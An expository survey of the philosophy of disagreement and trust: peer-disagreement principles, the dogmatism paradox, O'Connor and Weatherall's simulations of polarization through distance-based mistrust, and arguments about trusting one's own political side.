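Kelly notices that Elga's treatment depends on the order in which Ann learns things. If she hears first about the many moral questions on which she and Beth agree, she will count Beth as a peer, and the ban on bootstrapping will stop her from changing her mind about this when the disagreements emerge. If she hears about the disagreements first, she will never count Beth as a peer. She ends up with the same information in both cases, but can keep her moral views only in the second. This dependence on order also made it hard to defend updating on one report at a time.

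Ann may also be counting one disagreement several times. If Beth's views on infants and abortion both follow from her belief in souls, they are no more independent than the opinions of a guru's followers, and Ann has only one disagreement to count against her.

### When there is little common ground

Katia Vavova (2014) argues in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* that the more you disagree with someone, the more of your beliefs you have to set aside to judge them fairly, and the fewer you have left to show that they are as reliable as you are. Disagreement with a friend who shares all your moral views except the one on abortion should therefore trouble you more than disagreement with a homicidal sociopath who rejects all of them.

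Independence covers how to assess the other person, but not what to do when you have no independent grounds for judging their reliability. One possible rule is that you must compromise unless you have an independent reason to think that you are more reliable. Another is that you must compromise only to the extent that you have an independent reason to think that the other person is about as reliable as you are. Christensen prefers the second rule, and Vavova agrees. Christensen gives the example of a man who wears an aluminum foil hat and says Elvis told him that only people in foil hats can think straight. The first rule would require you to compromise with him, because he disputes nearly everything you could use to show that you are saner than he is.

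In such cases, Vavova says, the principle neither requires you to suspend judgment nor allows you to treat the other person as inferior. What you should believe depends on the rest of your evidence. Vavova admits that staying confident may look like the self-preference that Independence was supposed to prevent. But a disagreement matters because it suggests that you have made a mistake by your own standards, and someone with entirely different standards cannot show you that. When friends share most of their moral outlook and still disagree about an issue like capital punishment, Vavova thinks they should often suspend judgment. The evidence on such questions is unclear and people are prone to bias, so the friends had reason to be cautious even before they knew they disagreed.

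If the dispute is about the whole cluster, Vavova's position is less favorable to Ann than Elga's. Beth's disagreement may give Ann no reason to change her mind, but to anti-update, Ann would need an independent reason to think that Beth's opinions point away from the truth, and she has none.

### Knowing in advance that the other side is wrong

Some people may feel no need to assess the other person because they know that they are right. The philosopher Saul Kripke developed this thought into a paradox, which Gilbert Harman published in *Thought* (1973). Suppose you checked the timetable and know that your train leaves at 6:10. If it does, any evidence that it leaves at another time is misleading. You therefore know that such evidence is misleading, and it is sensible to ignore evidence you know to be misleading. So you can decide now to ignore the departure board, the loudspeaker and the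 ticket clerk if they give a different time. Each step seems reasonable, but together they imply that anyone who knows something may permanently ignore all evidence against it.

The standard reply, due to Harman, is that new evidence can destroy knowledge. You may know that the train leaves at 6:10 but lose that knowledge when the board shows 6:40, and then you no longer know that the board is misleading. This can happen even if the board is faulty and the train does leave at 6:10. Suppose your credence in 6:10 is 0.99, and the board is 100 times as likely to show 6:40 if the time has changed as if it hasn't. Your odds fall from 99 to 0.99, and your credence to just under 0.5. The probability that the board is misleading falls too, so a decision that rested on the earlier figure has lost its support. Only someone with a credence of exactly 1 could consistently keep to that decision, because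 no evidence can lower a credence of 1.

Kelly accepts that misleading evidence can destroy knowledge, but not that the disagreement of a peer always makes the two sides equally justified. The reply also helps explain why the earlier cases differ. Priscilla's belief is such weak evidence that you still know who lives in your apartment, so you can infer that she is wrong. Your friend's answer of $45 is strong enough evidence that you no longer know your share is $43, so you cannot infer that your friend is wrong. The reply doesn't settle how strong opposing evidence has to be to destroy knowledge, and people who overestimate what they know will also overestimate how much of that knowledge survives.

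### What each principle allows

All these views let a listener discount someone for errors on matters outside the dispute, such as the date the Second World War ended. They differ over cases like Jill's, in which she gives Ian's data less weight the further his credence is from hers on the question the data bear on. Under Independence, she cannot do this just because she thinks he is wrong about that question. She would need another reason, such as a record of careless laboratory work.

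Independence also threatens expectation-based updating, because your doubts about the school closure came from knowing that the council had enlarged the school, which is the reasoning behind your belief. Elga's rule is more lenient. It lets you take into account how absurd you find a claim, if you would have said beforehand that people who make claims you find that absurd are usually mistaken. It also lets Jill consider Ian's views on related questions, and so permits a good deal of trust by agreement. Vavova would let her do this only while they have enough common ground for her to judge him.

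Kelly thinks it matters whether Jill has read the evidence correctly. If she has, and sees that Ian keeps misreading it, she can reasonably trust his judgment less, but a colleague who has misread it cannot reasonably do so. Lord would let Jill rely on her original reasons when they are overwhelming or when Ian lacks them. None of these views allows her to decide in advance to ignore whatever Ian says.

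These arguments are about how to treat another person's opinion, but O'Connor and Weatherall's scientists share data. Even if Jill may disregard Ian's conclusion that the drug works, that alone gives her no reason to doubt his count of the patients who recovered.

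## What happens when a whole community discounts those who disagree

In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, scientists give less weight to a colleague's data the further the colleague's credence is from their own. This rule is called distance-based discounting. To see how the rule affects a community, O'Connor and Weatherall simulated groups in which everyone follows it and nobody reports anything false.

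### Two treatments

Suppose some doctors can give their patients either of two treatments. They know that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is new, and they know only that it is better or worse than A by a certain small margin. B is in fact better, but each doctor starts with a random credence that it is.

In every round, doctors with a credence below 0.5 use A and the rest use B, all on the same number of patients, and everyone sees all the results. The doctors already know how often A works, so they learn nothing new from its results. All the evidence about B comes from doctors who already think it is better. If every credence falls below 0.5, nobody tests B again and the group never discovers its mistake. When the doctors take one another's results at face value, they always end up agreeing, usually on the truth.

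Mistrust enters when Ian reports a result and Jill has to decide how likely it is that he really got it. O'Connor and Weatherall use a formula in which d is the difference between their credences, and m is a multiplier that sets how quickly mistrust grows with disagreement:

credence that the result is real = 1 − d × m × (1 − probability she gave that result beforehand)

If Jill and Ian agree exactly, d is 0 and she is certain that the result is real. If d × m is 1, his report leaves her credence in the result unchanged. O'Connor and Weatherall ran two versions of the model for larger disagreements. In one, Jill ignores Ian. In the other, she anti-updates, because his report lowers her credence in the result.

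Jill then applies Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which is the weighted average she used earlier for evidence she half trusted. Up to the point where she stops listening, the two steps reduce to one:

new credence = old credence + (1 − d × m) × (face-value credence − old credence)

So Jill's belief shifts only part of the way it would if she took Ian's evidence at face value. If m is 2 and her belief differs from Ian's by 0.3, it shifts 40% of the way.

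A Bayesian would respond in exactly this way if she thought there was a d × m probability that Ian had invented his result, and that invented results look just like the ones she expects to see. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) explores when such behavior can count as Bayesian. A listener with incomplete trust responds as if the report came from the stated experiment with some probability, which measures her trust, and otherwise from a different experiment. In these terms, Jill treats a colleague whose belief differs from hers by 0.3 as 60% likely to be making up his data, and one whose belief differs by 0.5 as certain to be making it up.

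### How one good result can lose a listener

In O'Connor and Weatherall's example, B works 60% of the time if it is better and 40% of the time if it is worse. Ian's credence that B is better is 0.6, so he tries B on ten patients, and seven recover. Each recovery multiplies the odds that B is better by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5, so the result has a likelihood ratio of about 5. Ian's credence rises to 0.88.

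Taking Ian's result at face value would move Jill from 0.3 to 0.68, but she goes only 40% of the way, to 0.45. Although both have moved toward the truth, the gap between them has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, so she will go only 14% of the way on his next report. She also stays with A at 0.45, whereas at 0.68 she would have started using B herself and getting results she trusts completely.

The table shows how the same report affects skeptics with different starting beliefs, when m is 2 and they ignore people they don't trust.

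| Jill's credence at first | After Ian's report, at face value | After Ian's report, with discounting | Gap between them afterward | How far she goes on his next report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 48% of the way |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 14% of the way |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.61 | nowhere |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.78 | nowhere |

If Jill starts with a credence of 0.2, Ian's successful result raises both their credences, but his rises so much more that she stops listening to him. She will listen again only if B does badly enough to bring his credence back toward hers.

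With anti-updating, her credence that B is better falls from 0.27 to 0.23 if Ian again reports seven recoveries in ten, because she becomes certain that he did not get that result. Three more such reports lower it to 0.14, even though each result, if real, would favor B.

How many people become unreachable depends on m. Once the doctors who use B have credences of 0.99, they cannot influence anyone with a credence below about 0.08 if m is 1.1, or below about 0.32 if m is 1.5. If m is slightly more than 2, they cannot influence anyone still using A. If m is 1 or less, nobody is ever completely out of reach, so the group cannot split permanently.

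### What the simulations found

O'Connor and Weatherall simulated groups of 2 to 20 scientists, who each ran between 1 and 100 tests per round. They varied B's success rate from 0.501 to 0.8 and m from 0 to 3, and ran each combination 1,000 times. Across all settings in the version without anti-updating, 40% of runs ended in agreement on the truth, 10% in agreement on the falsehood, and 50% in polarization, with some scientists almost certain B was better and the rest permanently convinced it was not.

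They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because they depend on which settings go into the average. Polarization also includes runs in which a single scientist held out against all the others, so the figure of 50% does not mean that half the groups split evenly. Larger groups polarized slightly more often, partly because they were more likely to contain at least one firm skeptic.

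Polarization and false belief both became more common as mistrust (m) rose, because more skeptics could no longer be persuaded. A large advantage for B helped, since strong evidence can persuade skeptics before they stop listening, but when mistrust was high enough, almost every group split anyway. Groups that anti-updated polarized slightly more often and usually ended up with more false beliefs than groups that only ignored those who disagreed.

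Mistrust delays agreement even when it cannot split a group permanently. At m = 1, groups took two or three times as long on average to agree as groups that took reports at face value. *Ignorance in Social Networks* tested whether this delay depends on the exact formula by making mistrust grow with the square of the difference in credence, which weakens it, or with the square root, which strengthens it. The table shows the average number of rounds groups took to agree on the truth, counting only the runs in which they did.

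| Setting | Face value | Squared difference | Plain difference (m = 1) | Square root of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 agents, B better by 0.001, 16 tests each | 5,121 | 7,867 | 14,649 | 19,215 |
| 16 agents, B better by 0.01, 16 tests each | 53 | 78 | 129 | 228 |
| 64 agents, B better by 0.001, 64 tests each | 419 | 688 | 1,575 | 2,987 |

O'Connor and Weatherall tried other formulas too, including a logistic curve and an exponential one. All of them produce lasting polarization if people ignore each other entirely beyond some distance. If even a little influence remains at every distance, the skeptics eventually change their minds, but this can take so long that the group is polarized for practical purposes.

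### Chronic Lyme disease

O'Connor and Weatherall's real-world example is a dispute among doctors. In the 1970s the rheumatologist Allen Steere identified Lyme disease as a new tick-borne illness, and the entomologist Willy Burgdorfer later isolated the bacterium that causes it. Antibiotics often made a drastic difference to patients. In the early 1990s Steere began to worry that doctors were using Lyme as a catchall diagnosis for people with similar symptoms, and prescribing harmful antibiotics to patients who did not need them. Angry patients sent him death threats during that decade.

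The dispute over chronic Lyme is about whether the infection can survive a short course of antibiotics, and whether long courses help. Some physicians, who call themselves "Lyme-literate", treat patients for chronic Lyme with months of intravenous antibiotics. They point to studies in which macaques still tested positive after intense treatment. Most physicians think the symptoms come from damage the infection has already done, or from other poorly understood conditions such as fibromyalgia. They point out that randomized trials found no benefit from long-term antibiotics, and that many patients do not test positive for Lyme.

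Both groups apparently want to help the patients, and both can read the same articles. But mainstream physicians tend to regard their opponents as quacks, and the Lyme-literate physicians think Steere's side is influenced by industry. O'Connor and Weatherall conclude that a community can split like this if people mistrust the data of those who disagree with them, even without bad researchers, corruption or motivated reasoning.

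The model shows only that such mistrust could be enough to cause the split. The physicians also suspect one another of incompetence and financial motives, which would be good reasons to discount one another's evidence if the suspicions were true. In the model, only people who believe in B produce evidence about it, and those who doubt it are the ones who get stuck in error. In the Lyme dispute, however, researchers have tested the disputed treatment in randomized trials, and the results favor the doubters.

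### Why unrelated beliefs line up

Weatherall and O'Connor tested whether mistrust alone could produce clusters of unrelated beliefs, such as those about climate science and guns. They gave each agent two separate questions of the same kind as before, each with its own treatments A and B. An agent now judges a colleague by both credences. The distance between two agents is the straight-line distance between their positions on a square with one credence on each axis, so it is at most about 1.41, when they are certain of opposite answers to both questions.

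Suppose Jill has a credence of 0.9 on the first question and 0.3 on the second, and m is 1.5. Ian is at 0.9 and 0.6, a distance of 0.3 from Jill, so when he reports data on the second question, she shifts her credence 55% as far as she would if she fully trusted the data. Another colleague, Kim, is at 0.2 and 0.6. Kim agrees with Ian about the second question and may have identical data on it, but Jill ignores her because their disagreement over the first question puts them 0.76 apart. Jill therefore learns about the second question only from people who agree with her about the first, like a vaccine skeptic who takes advice on homeopathy only from other vaccine skeptics.

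When agents judged each other by their beliefs on both questions, those beliefs became correlated. Weatherall and O'Connor found that the correlation was always higher than in comparison groups, whose members judged each other separately on each question. The beliefs also became correlated when half of the agents started out certain of one answer to the first question and half certain of the other. The two halves then tended to take opposite sides on the second question, and which half was right was a matter of chance. With three questions, the correlation was still higher than in the comparison groups, but usually by less.

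The correlation weakened when m was high because of the distances between people's beliefs. Someone who is certain that B is better on both questions is at a distance of 1 from a person who shares only one of these beliefs and is certain that the other is false, and 1.41 from a person who rejects both. If m is between 0.71 and 1, only the person who rejects both ignores their evidence. The person who shares one belief keeps learning from evidence about the other and is eventually persuaded. A group that splits permanently on both questions therefore forms two camps that disagree about both, and the beliefs are perfectly correlated. If m is above 1, the person who shares one belief also ignores the evidence, so mixed beliefs can persist and the correlation is weaker.

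Once m exceeds 1, people who share only one belief also stop listening to each other. The group can then split into four camps, one for each combination of beliefs. If the camps were the same size, the correlation between the two beliefs would be zero, even though each camp would distrust the others. A low correlation here is a sign of more mistrust.

These results depend on how people combine their impressions of one another. In the model, a disagreement on any subject adds to the distance between two people. If Jill instead judged each colleague by the subject on which they agreed most, comparing beliefs on more subjects could only bring people closer together.

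### When people choose whom to talk to

The agents in these simulations hear from everyone and discount what they hear. In ordinary life, people also avoid those who disagree with them. *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (2026) studies this tendency, which sociologists call homophily. Its agents exchange evidence along with information about the accuracy of the equipment that produced it. They cooperate and process the evidence well, but they are more likely to meet others whose beliefs resemble their own.

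Agents whose first observations are misleading therefore tend to meet others with the same mistake. When homophily was high, this group did better if agents could exchange less evidence in each meeting. That is surprising if one thinks communication simply adds to what people know. It also shows that a group can run into trouble even when no one distrusts any report.

*Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily* (2026) considers people who learn about a risky action by watching others try it. In this setting homophily, the tendency to mix mostly with one's own group, can improve learning or damage it. It damages learning in a group whose members seldom take the risk, because they see too few attempts and all settle on the safe action. Doctors who use A and ignore everyone who uses B are in a similar position.

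A split among scientists can also affect people outside the field. *How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake* (2025) builds on O'Connor and Weatherall's work and notes that scientists' preference for like-minded colleagues can sometimes increase polarization. It also cites experiments in which people believed scientific findings slightly less when they thought scientists disagreed.

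### Good for Jill and bad for the group?

Weatherall and O'Connor say that the way their agents update beliefs "is defensible" for an individual but makes a whole community's beliefs much less accurate.

Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011), in *The Independence Thesis*, made this idea precise by proving theorems about communities of scientists who, much like the doctors, choose between actions with uncertain payoffs. They used four criteria for what makes a method rational, and showed that some versions of the thesis are true and others false. Some methods that work well for a lone scientist are bad for a community, and some that would be irrational for a lone scientist are acceptable when everyone uses them. For instance, a scientist who refused to give up a favorite theory would learn little alone, but might keep a good theory under consideration until colleagues had tested it properly.

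Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, urge skepticism about supposed real cases of rational groups with irrational members. They suggest that people in one well-known example are better understood as cooperating. Distance-based discounting is meant to illustrate the other half of the independence thesis, that reasonable individuals can form a group that does badly.

But the rule probably isn't good for Jill even when she is considered on her own. Everyone in the model is honest and competent, yet she treats colleagues as though they were probably inventing their data. Suppose again that she is at 0.3, Ian is at 0.6, m is 2, and he is about to report on ten patients. Averaged over the results she should expect, her squared error will be about 0.15 if she takes his report at face value, 0.17 if she discounts it, and 0.21 if she ignores it. If Ian really did invent 60%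 of his results, she would be right to discount them, because her error would be 0.20 with the discount, 0.21 if she ignored the report, and 0.22 if she took it at face value.

On this view, the group does badly largely because its members misjudge how trustworthy the others are, and each of them is worse off as a result. A rule that matched trust to reliability would not have this effect in a community of honest people, because they would believe one another's data.

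O'Connor and Weatherall could answer that Jill does not know that her colleagues are honest, and has to use whatever signs she has. This justifies some caution, but in the model disagreement is a very poor sign of dishonesty. The doctors' first credences are random, so a doctor at 0.9 is no more or less reliable than one at 0.1. Later, high credences mostly belong to people who have seen B succeed and believed it, so a skeptic who trusts people less the further their credences are from her own discounts the people who are right.

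Jill also sees everything that Ian sees. *Change My View?* (2026) describes the O'Connor–Weatherall models as attempts to account for how good other people's evidence is. It also cites Kelly's warning that treating a peer's judgment as further evidence may count the shared evidence twice. Here Ian's credence reflects the shared data, his random starting point and his habits of discounting, so Jill can't learn from it whether he counted his patients correctly.

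The rule also discounts a report equally whether it supports or contradicts what its source believes. If Ian is sure that B is better and reports that it failed nine patients out of ten, bias can hardly explain the report. Jill still discounts it as heavily as she would a report of nine recoveries. A listener who suspected Ian of favoring B would give more weight to his reports of its failures than to his reports of its successes.

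Mistrust can still affect a group differently from an individual, because one person's mistrust changes what others can learn. When Jill ignores Ian and goes on using A, she produces no evidence about B, so everyone else has less to learn from. Mistrust can occasionally help others, though. Weatherall and O'Connor found that a little mistrust, up to m = 0.71 with two questions, slightly increased the share of true beliefs. They think this is probably because a group that learns quickly may give up on B after a few unlucky results, whereas one that learns slowly is still testing it when better results come in.

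Zollman had found a similar effect in 2007, in which small communities with fewer connections were slower but more often right. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2015) reran those simulations with a wider range of settings, and the benefit disappeared in most of them. The benefit was largest when groups were small, tests were few and B was only slightly better than A. So it would be rash to recommend mistrust for the sake of the group, or to rely on any one of these simulations without checking whether its result holds under other settings.

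These criticisms apply to a community of honest people, which the authors agree is a limitation. In the 2025 lecture *Polarization and Factionalization*, Weatherall says that the models put agents in a very good position to learn and that mistrust can be useful when some sources are unreliable. Holman and Bruner's biased agent is such a source. But even when a few liars are present, distance in belief is a good way to find them only if they tend to hold unusual opinions.

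### The order of the reports

Distance-based discounting also conflicts with consistency, the most basic standard of rationality. Suppose Jill, Ian and Kim are all at 0.5, and m is 2. Ian reports seven recoveries in ten with B, and Kim reports three in ten. The results cancel out, so Jill should end where she started.

If she hears Ian first, she trusts him completely because they agree, and moves to 0.84. She now differs from Kim by 0.34, so she goes only a third of the way back and ends at 0.72. If she hears Kim first, she ends at 0.28. The evidence is the same in both cases, but the order in which she hears it determines which treatment she uses next.

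The order of the reports can even decide whose evidence Jill uses. Suppose that her credence that B is better is 0.6, and that both colleagues are certain B is better, although one reports only one recovery in ten and the other reports none. Whichever report she hears first lowers her credence to just below 0.5, about 0.49 in either case, and she then ignores the other report, which is half of the evidence.

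Expectation-based updating has a similar problem when a listener takes reports one at a time. Here it is hard to see how any repair could keep the polarization. The groups split because skeptics eventually stop listening to people whose beliefs are too far from their own, and that distance depends on what the skeptics have already heard.

In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg show how to remove the effect of order from Jeffrey's rule. Suppose you think some event is 40% likely and a newspaper columnist says 80%. You could split the difference and settle on 60%. But given some neutral assumptions, multiplying the odds, which gives 73%, is the only way of combining the figures that always makes the order irrelevant. Multiplying the odds would not remove the effect of order from distance-based discounting, because Jill would still give each colleague's figure a weight that changes with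 her own opinion.

The model may still describe how people behave, since real people may well take whoever speaks first more seriously. But these problems are a reason not to describe the split as what happens when perfectly rational scientists share their data.

### Seeing one's own polarization coming

People can polarize without anyone reasoning badly. In *Bayesian Polarization* (2025), two Bayesian agents who observe the same public signal about a question with at least two dimensions can end up further apart in their opinions. For example, someone who thinks a health agency is honest and someone who thinks it is corrupt may draw opposite conclusions from its announcement that a drug is safe.

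The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that there is a limit to what such models can explain. A standard Bayesian cannot expect their credence to move in a particular direction, a condition philosophers call Reflection. In the earlier example of the test, a person with a credence of 0.5 thinks they are equally likely to move to 0.8 or 0.2, so the credence they expect on average is still 0.5. If they expected to become more confident, they would already have a reason to be more confident now.

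Dorst includes O'Connor and Weatherall's work among the explanations that this affects. Jill does satisfy Reflection in the version without anti-updating. She moves a fixed fraction of the way toward her face-value credence, and she expects that credence to equal her current one on average. So if she starts at 0.2, she cannot foresee that she will get stuck there or drift in any direction. Only an observer who knows that B is better and that Ian is honest can predict that she will miss the truth.

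Real people, however, can often predict how their opinions will change. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. He had no view on whether there is a real distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is. Most Oxford students accepted the distinction and most Harvard students rejected it, so once he had chosen, he could tell which way his opinion would move. But choosing Oxford gave him no evidence about whether the distinction is real. Similarly, Dorst went to a liberal university in a liberal city while an old friend went to work in a conservative town, and both could have guessed how their views on guns would change.

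Dorst avoids the common conclusion that such changes of mind are irrational by giving up the assumption that a rational person always knows what the evidence supports. Suppose you see a word with some letters missing, and your credence that it can be completed is 0.5. If you find a word that fits, you should be certain. If you don't, you may have missed one, so it is unclear how far your credence should fall, and Dorst thinks it should stay near 0.5. If you have a one-in-four chance of finding a word, and otherwise drop only to 0.45, your average credence after searching is 0.59. You therefore expect the search to make you both more accurate and more confident that the word can be completed.

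Over many such searches, a person could predictably become confident of something they had doubted. Dorst suggests that the same thing happens when people look for flaws in arguments they disagree with, because finding a flaw gives them clear evidence, while failing to find one leaves them unsure. This is controversial because a standard Bayesian would say that the failed search should lower the person's credence to one third, which restores the average to 0.5. If Dorst is right, two people's opinions can diverge even when both take reasonable steps and neither distrusts the other.

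## Trusting people of one's own political side

The scientists in O'Connor and Weatherall's model know exactly how confident their colleagues are. Real people seldom know this, but they often know which party a neighbor or a television host supports, and they can infer a good deal about that person's views from it. Joshi's *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* describes a survey in which 406 people recruited online gave their views on nine subjects, including abortion, a carbon tax, gun control and the minimum wage. Where people placed themselves between left and right correlated with each of the nine answers at between 0.48 and 0.58. For comparison, the correlation between height and weight among male students is about 0.4. Party is therefore a convenient proxy for agreement, and trusting one's own side is probably the most common form of trust based on agreement.

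Partisan differences in trust can be very large. Millar (2023), in *Partisan Epistemology and Misplaced Trust*, cites a 2020 survey about whom Americans trusted on COVID-19. In that survey, 86% of Republicans had at least a good amount of trust in Donald Trump and 36% in medical experts, compared with 6% and 92% of Democrats. In another poll that year, 40% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats thought that flu caused more deaths than COVID-19. Millar thinks this kind of trust explains much of why people believe misinformation, and adds that the best-known recent examples may involve conservatives only by historical accident.

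### Why a shared party might be a good sign

Rini (2017) argues in *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology* that favoring one's own side is not always a vice. A person's party reflects that person's values. When I learn that a speaker supports my party, I learn that "she tends to get normative questions right (by my normative lights)", so I have reason to think her a better judge of such questions than a stranger or an opponent. Rini extends the argument to some reports of fact. Someone who passes on a political news story implies that it deserves attention, and people who share my values are better placed to judge what deserves mine.

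The argument works best for conclusions that combine facts with values, as in the health care example in *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (van Doorn, 2024). Suppose one health plan is cheaper and another covers more people, and you care most about coverage. An expert who cares most about cost may recommend the wrong plan for you without making a mistake. An equally knowledgeable expert who shares your values will recommend the plan you would choose if you knew as much. But if either expert reports that the second plan covers two million more people, the figure is no more accurate when it comes from the one who shares your values. To trust the other expert's figure less, you would need a reason to think that expert had distorted it.

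The philosopher Alex Worsnip makes a similar objection to the part of Rini's argument about news. Someone may be good at judging which stories would be important if true, but bad at judging which are true. Defenders reply that values also affect how people handle facts. Van Doorn points out that values influence how much evidence a person requires before asserting something. Someone in a rural area whose job depends on a polluting industry might want stronger evidence for climate change than a scientist who has never thought about such jobs. That is a reason to interpret the scientist's assertion carefully, but not to ignore it. If the scientist asserts things once they are 80% likely and the listener would wait for 95%, the listener has still learned that a well-informed person finds the claim at least 80% likely.

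The philosopher Neil Levy defends partisans more broadly. In *What should educators do about bad beliefs?*, Levy (2026) uses "bad beliefs" for beliefs that conflict with settled expert opinion when the believer is well placed to know about the conflict, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism. He thinks that people with bad beliefs are mostly relying on people they trust, as everyone does, whereas most explanations attribute such beliefs to irrationality or faults of character.

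Even scientists have to trust work they cannot check. Levy cites a physics paper with 99 authors. One subgroup spent sixty person-years on it, so the other authors could not have repeated its work. Sensible listeners look for sources who are competent and benevolent toward them. Leaders of one's own party seem to be both, because their position suggests that they know about politics and their values suggest that they will not exploit people like oneself. On this account, a voter who follows party leaders into denying climate change reasons much like one who accepts it because scientists do, but trusts different people.

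Distrust of official sources can also have good grounds. Levy notes that distrust of health advice is highest in groups with the worst health, some of which have suffered neglect and unethical experiments. In such cases he thinks the remedy is for institutions to become more trustworthy.

Some reported beliefs seem too strange for anyone to have reached sensibly. Levy and colleagues asked 1,044 Australians about six conspiracy theories from earlier research and one they had invented, in which the Canadian military was breeding giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries. Those who endorsed the raccoon theory also endorsed an average of 4.08 of the other six, compared with 0.50 among those who rejected it. More than half of those who endorsed it also endorsed two incompatible theories, that the coronavirus does not exist and that mobile networks spread it. Levy concludes that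 many people who report bizarre beliefs are joking or making a point, which leaves fewer bad beliefs to explain. Beliefs such as vaccine skepticism are harder to attribute to joking, and his defense of them depends on how good a sign of competence a party leader's position is.

### Being right about everything

Belonging to the same party is a sign of good judgment only if the party's members have good judgment. Joshi doubts that a committed supporter of either main American party can reasonably be confident of this. The nine subjects in the survey seem largely unrelated, since a view on abortion does not commit anyone to a view on the minimum wage. Yet the most consistent partisans take their party's position on all of them.

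Suppose someone is right 70% of the time on each of five independent issues. The probability of being right on all five is 0.7^5, or about 17%. On nine issues it is 4%, and a person would need to be right 93% of the time on each to have an even chance of being right on all nine. A person can reasonably have a credence of 0.7 in each of five party positions as long as they expect to be wrong about one or two, but the calculation is a problem for people who are sure of all five.

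Joshi's main argument is about the opposing side. If one side is right about 90% of the yes-or-no questions that divide the parties, the other is right about only 10%, which is far worse than chance. Ignorance alone does not explain such a poor record. On a hard physics quiz, physicists would give similar answers and everyone else's would be scattered, whereas in politics the answers fall into two clusters. One basic mistake can cause many others, but only on related questions. An engineer with the wrong figure for the moon's gravity, for example, would miscalculate every part of a landing. Joshi finds it more plausible that supporters of both parties hold many of their views for reasons unconnected with the truth.

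However, the other side could do worse than a coin toss on the disputed questions without being systematically wrong about politics. Suppose my side is right about 80% of all political questions, and the other side's leaders are only guessing and so are right about 50%. If their errors are independent of ours, the two sides disagree about half of the questions, and mine is right about 80% of those. The guesses would also form a cluster if voters copied their leaders. Joshi allows for something like this, noting that a merely unreliable side would be wrong about most of what it disputed with a reliable one.

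This reply requires a large difference between the sides. If the other side answers 60% of all questions correctly, one's own side would have to answer 93% correctly to be right in 90% of the disagreements. A supporter would need evidence of that difference from outside the disputed questions, since each side could use its own answers to those questions to conclude that it is the more reliable one.

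Joshi looks for such evidence and finds little. Neither side is clearly more intelligent, tolerant or generous. Conservatives are more likely to doubt climate scientists, but their views on economic policy are often closer to those of economists, and more liberals than conservatives take astrology seriously. Party strategists might bundle unrelated positions to attract voters, but both parties have a reason to do that. Joshi thinks the most promising evidence is the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that conservatives give more weight than liberals to loyalty, authority and sanctity. A liberal could say that these concerns mislead conservatives, and a conservative could say that liberals miss part of morality, but either would still have to show it.

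None of this refutes Rini's point about values, but it weakens the argument that people on my side must have good judgment because they agree with me about so much. If most of us took our positions from the same party, agreement on nine issues is little more evidence of good judgment than agreement on one. Weatherall and O'Connor's simulated agents acquired bundles of unrelated beliefs just by trusting agents who thought as they did.

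People may get even their values from their party. Van Doorn discusses this objection, which the philosopher Elise Woodard bases partly on research by the political scientist Matthew Levendusky. When people resolved a mismatch between their position on an issue and their party, they changed their position 53% of the time and their party only 28% of the time. If I learned a value from my party, the party would agree with me whether or not the value was sound, so its agreement is no evidence that it judges well.

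Van Doorn replies that it can be sensible to follow politicians who know more than you do. He also points out that parties draw support from particular classes, regions and races, whose members know their own problems firsthand. A farmer therefore has good reason to believe other farmers about what a new regulation would do to farms, but their experience gives them no special authority on vaccines.

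### When a better source is at hand

Millar accepts that a shared party is a sign of some competence and goodwill, and that people who rely on it are usually trying to find the truth. But they give it too much weight when a better source is available. For example, a conservative who wanted to know whether COVID-19 vaccines were safe could listen to the television host Tucker Carlson or to Anthony Fauci, then the US government's best-known expert on infectious diseases. Millar allows the conservative to count Carlson's politics in his favor and Fauci's against him. But the conservative also knows that only Fauci has the training to assess a vaccine, and that should matter more than their politics.

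Levy's emphasis on benevolence suggests a reason to trust one's own side over experts, since an expert who wishes you harm may be a worse source than a friendly amateur. Millar doubts that the risk of deception is great enough to justify this. Suppose a scientist forms the right opinion 90% of the time, and a commentator who would never lie to you does so 55% of the time. If you think there is a 20% chance that the scientist will tell you the opposite of what they believe, you should still expect their reports to be right 74% of the time. The commentator would be the better source only if you put the chance of deception above about 44%.

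A public statement is also a poor way to deceive only one's opponents. If Fauci had misled Republicans about vaccines on television, he would have misled Democrats too. A suspicious conservative might answer that Fauci would deceive his own side if it served his purposes. Millar replies that conservatives would then need a reason to think their own leaders would not do the same.

Millar thinks that even listeners who sincerely believe the scientists are incompetent are unreasonable to prefer the commentator, because they usually got this belief from commentators and politicians who are in no position to judge scientists. These listeners also have their own evidence that scientists know what they are doing, such as medicines that work, which Goldman would count as a track record. A listener who accepts Carlson's word that vaccines are dangerous and that Fauci is a fraud has only one source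 for both claims. But people whose families have suffered from medical neglect have their own grounds for distrust. Their case is the best support for Levy's view, but Millar describes a different case.

Van Doorn accepts that people sometimes give party too much weight, but denies that this shows indifference to the truth, since people who want to be accurate can still misjudge their sources. He adds that trusting one's own side becomes more reasonable as an issue becomes more polarized, because opponents then have more to gain from misleading you. But your own leaders also have more to gain, and they need your vote. Van Doorn cites Worsnip's warning that people's own side can exploit them.

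Van Doorn also argues that partisans hold fewer false beliefs than surveys suggest. In one experiment, small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions by at least 60%, which suggests that many had known the answer but preferred to cheer for their side. Levy thinks people may instead have given the answers they expected the researchers to believe, in order to get the money.

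### Motivated reasoning and rational distrust

Many psychologists explain people's trust in their own political side as motivated reasoning, in which a person evaluates information with some aim other than accuracy. The legal scholar Dan Kahan holds that the aim is often to protect one's standing in a group, because sharing its beliefs brings friendship and support.

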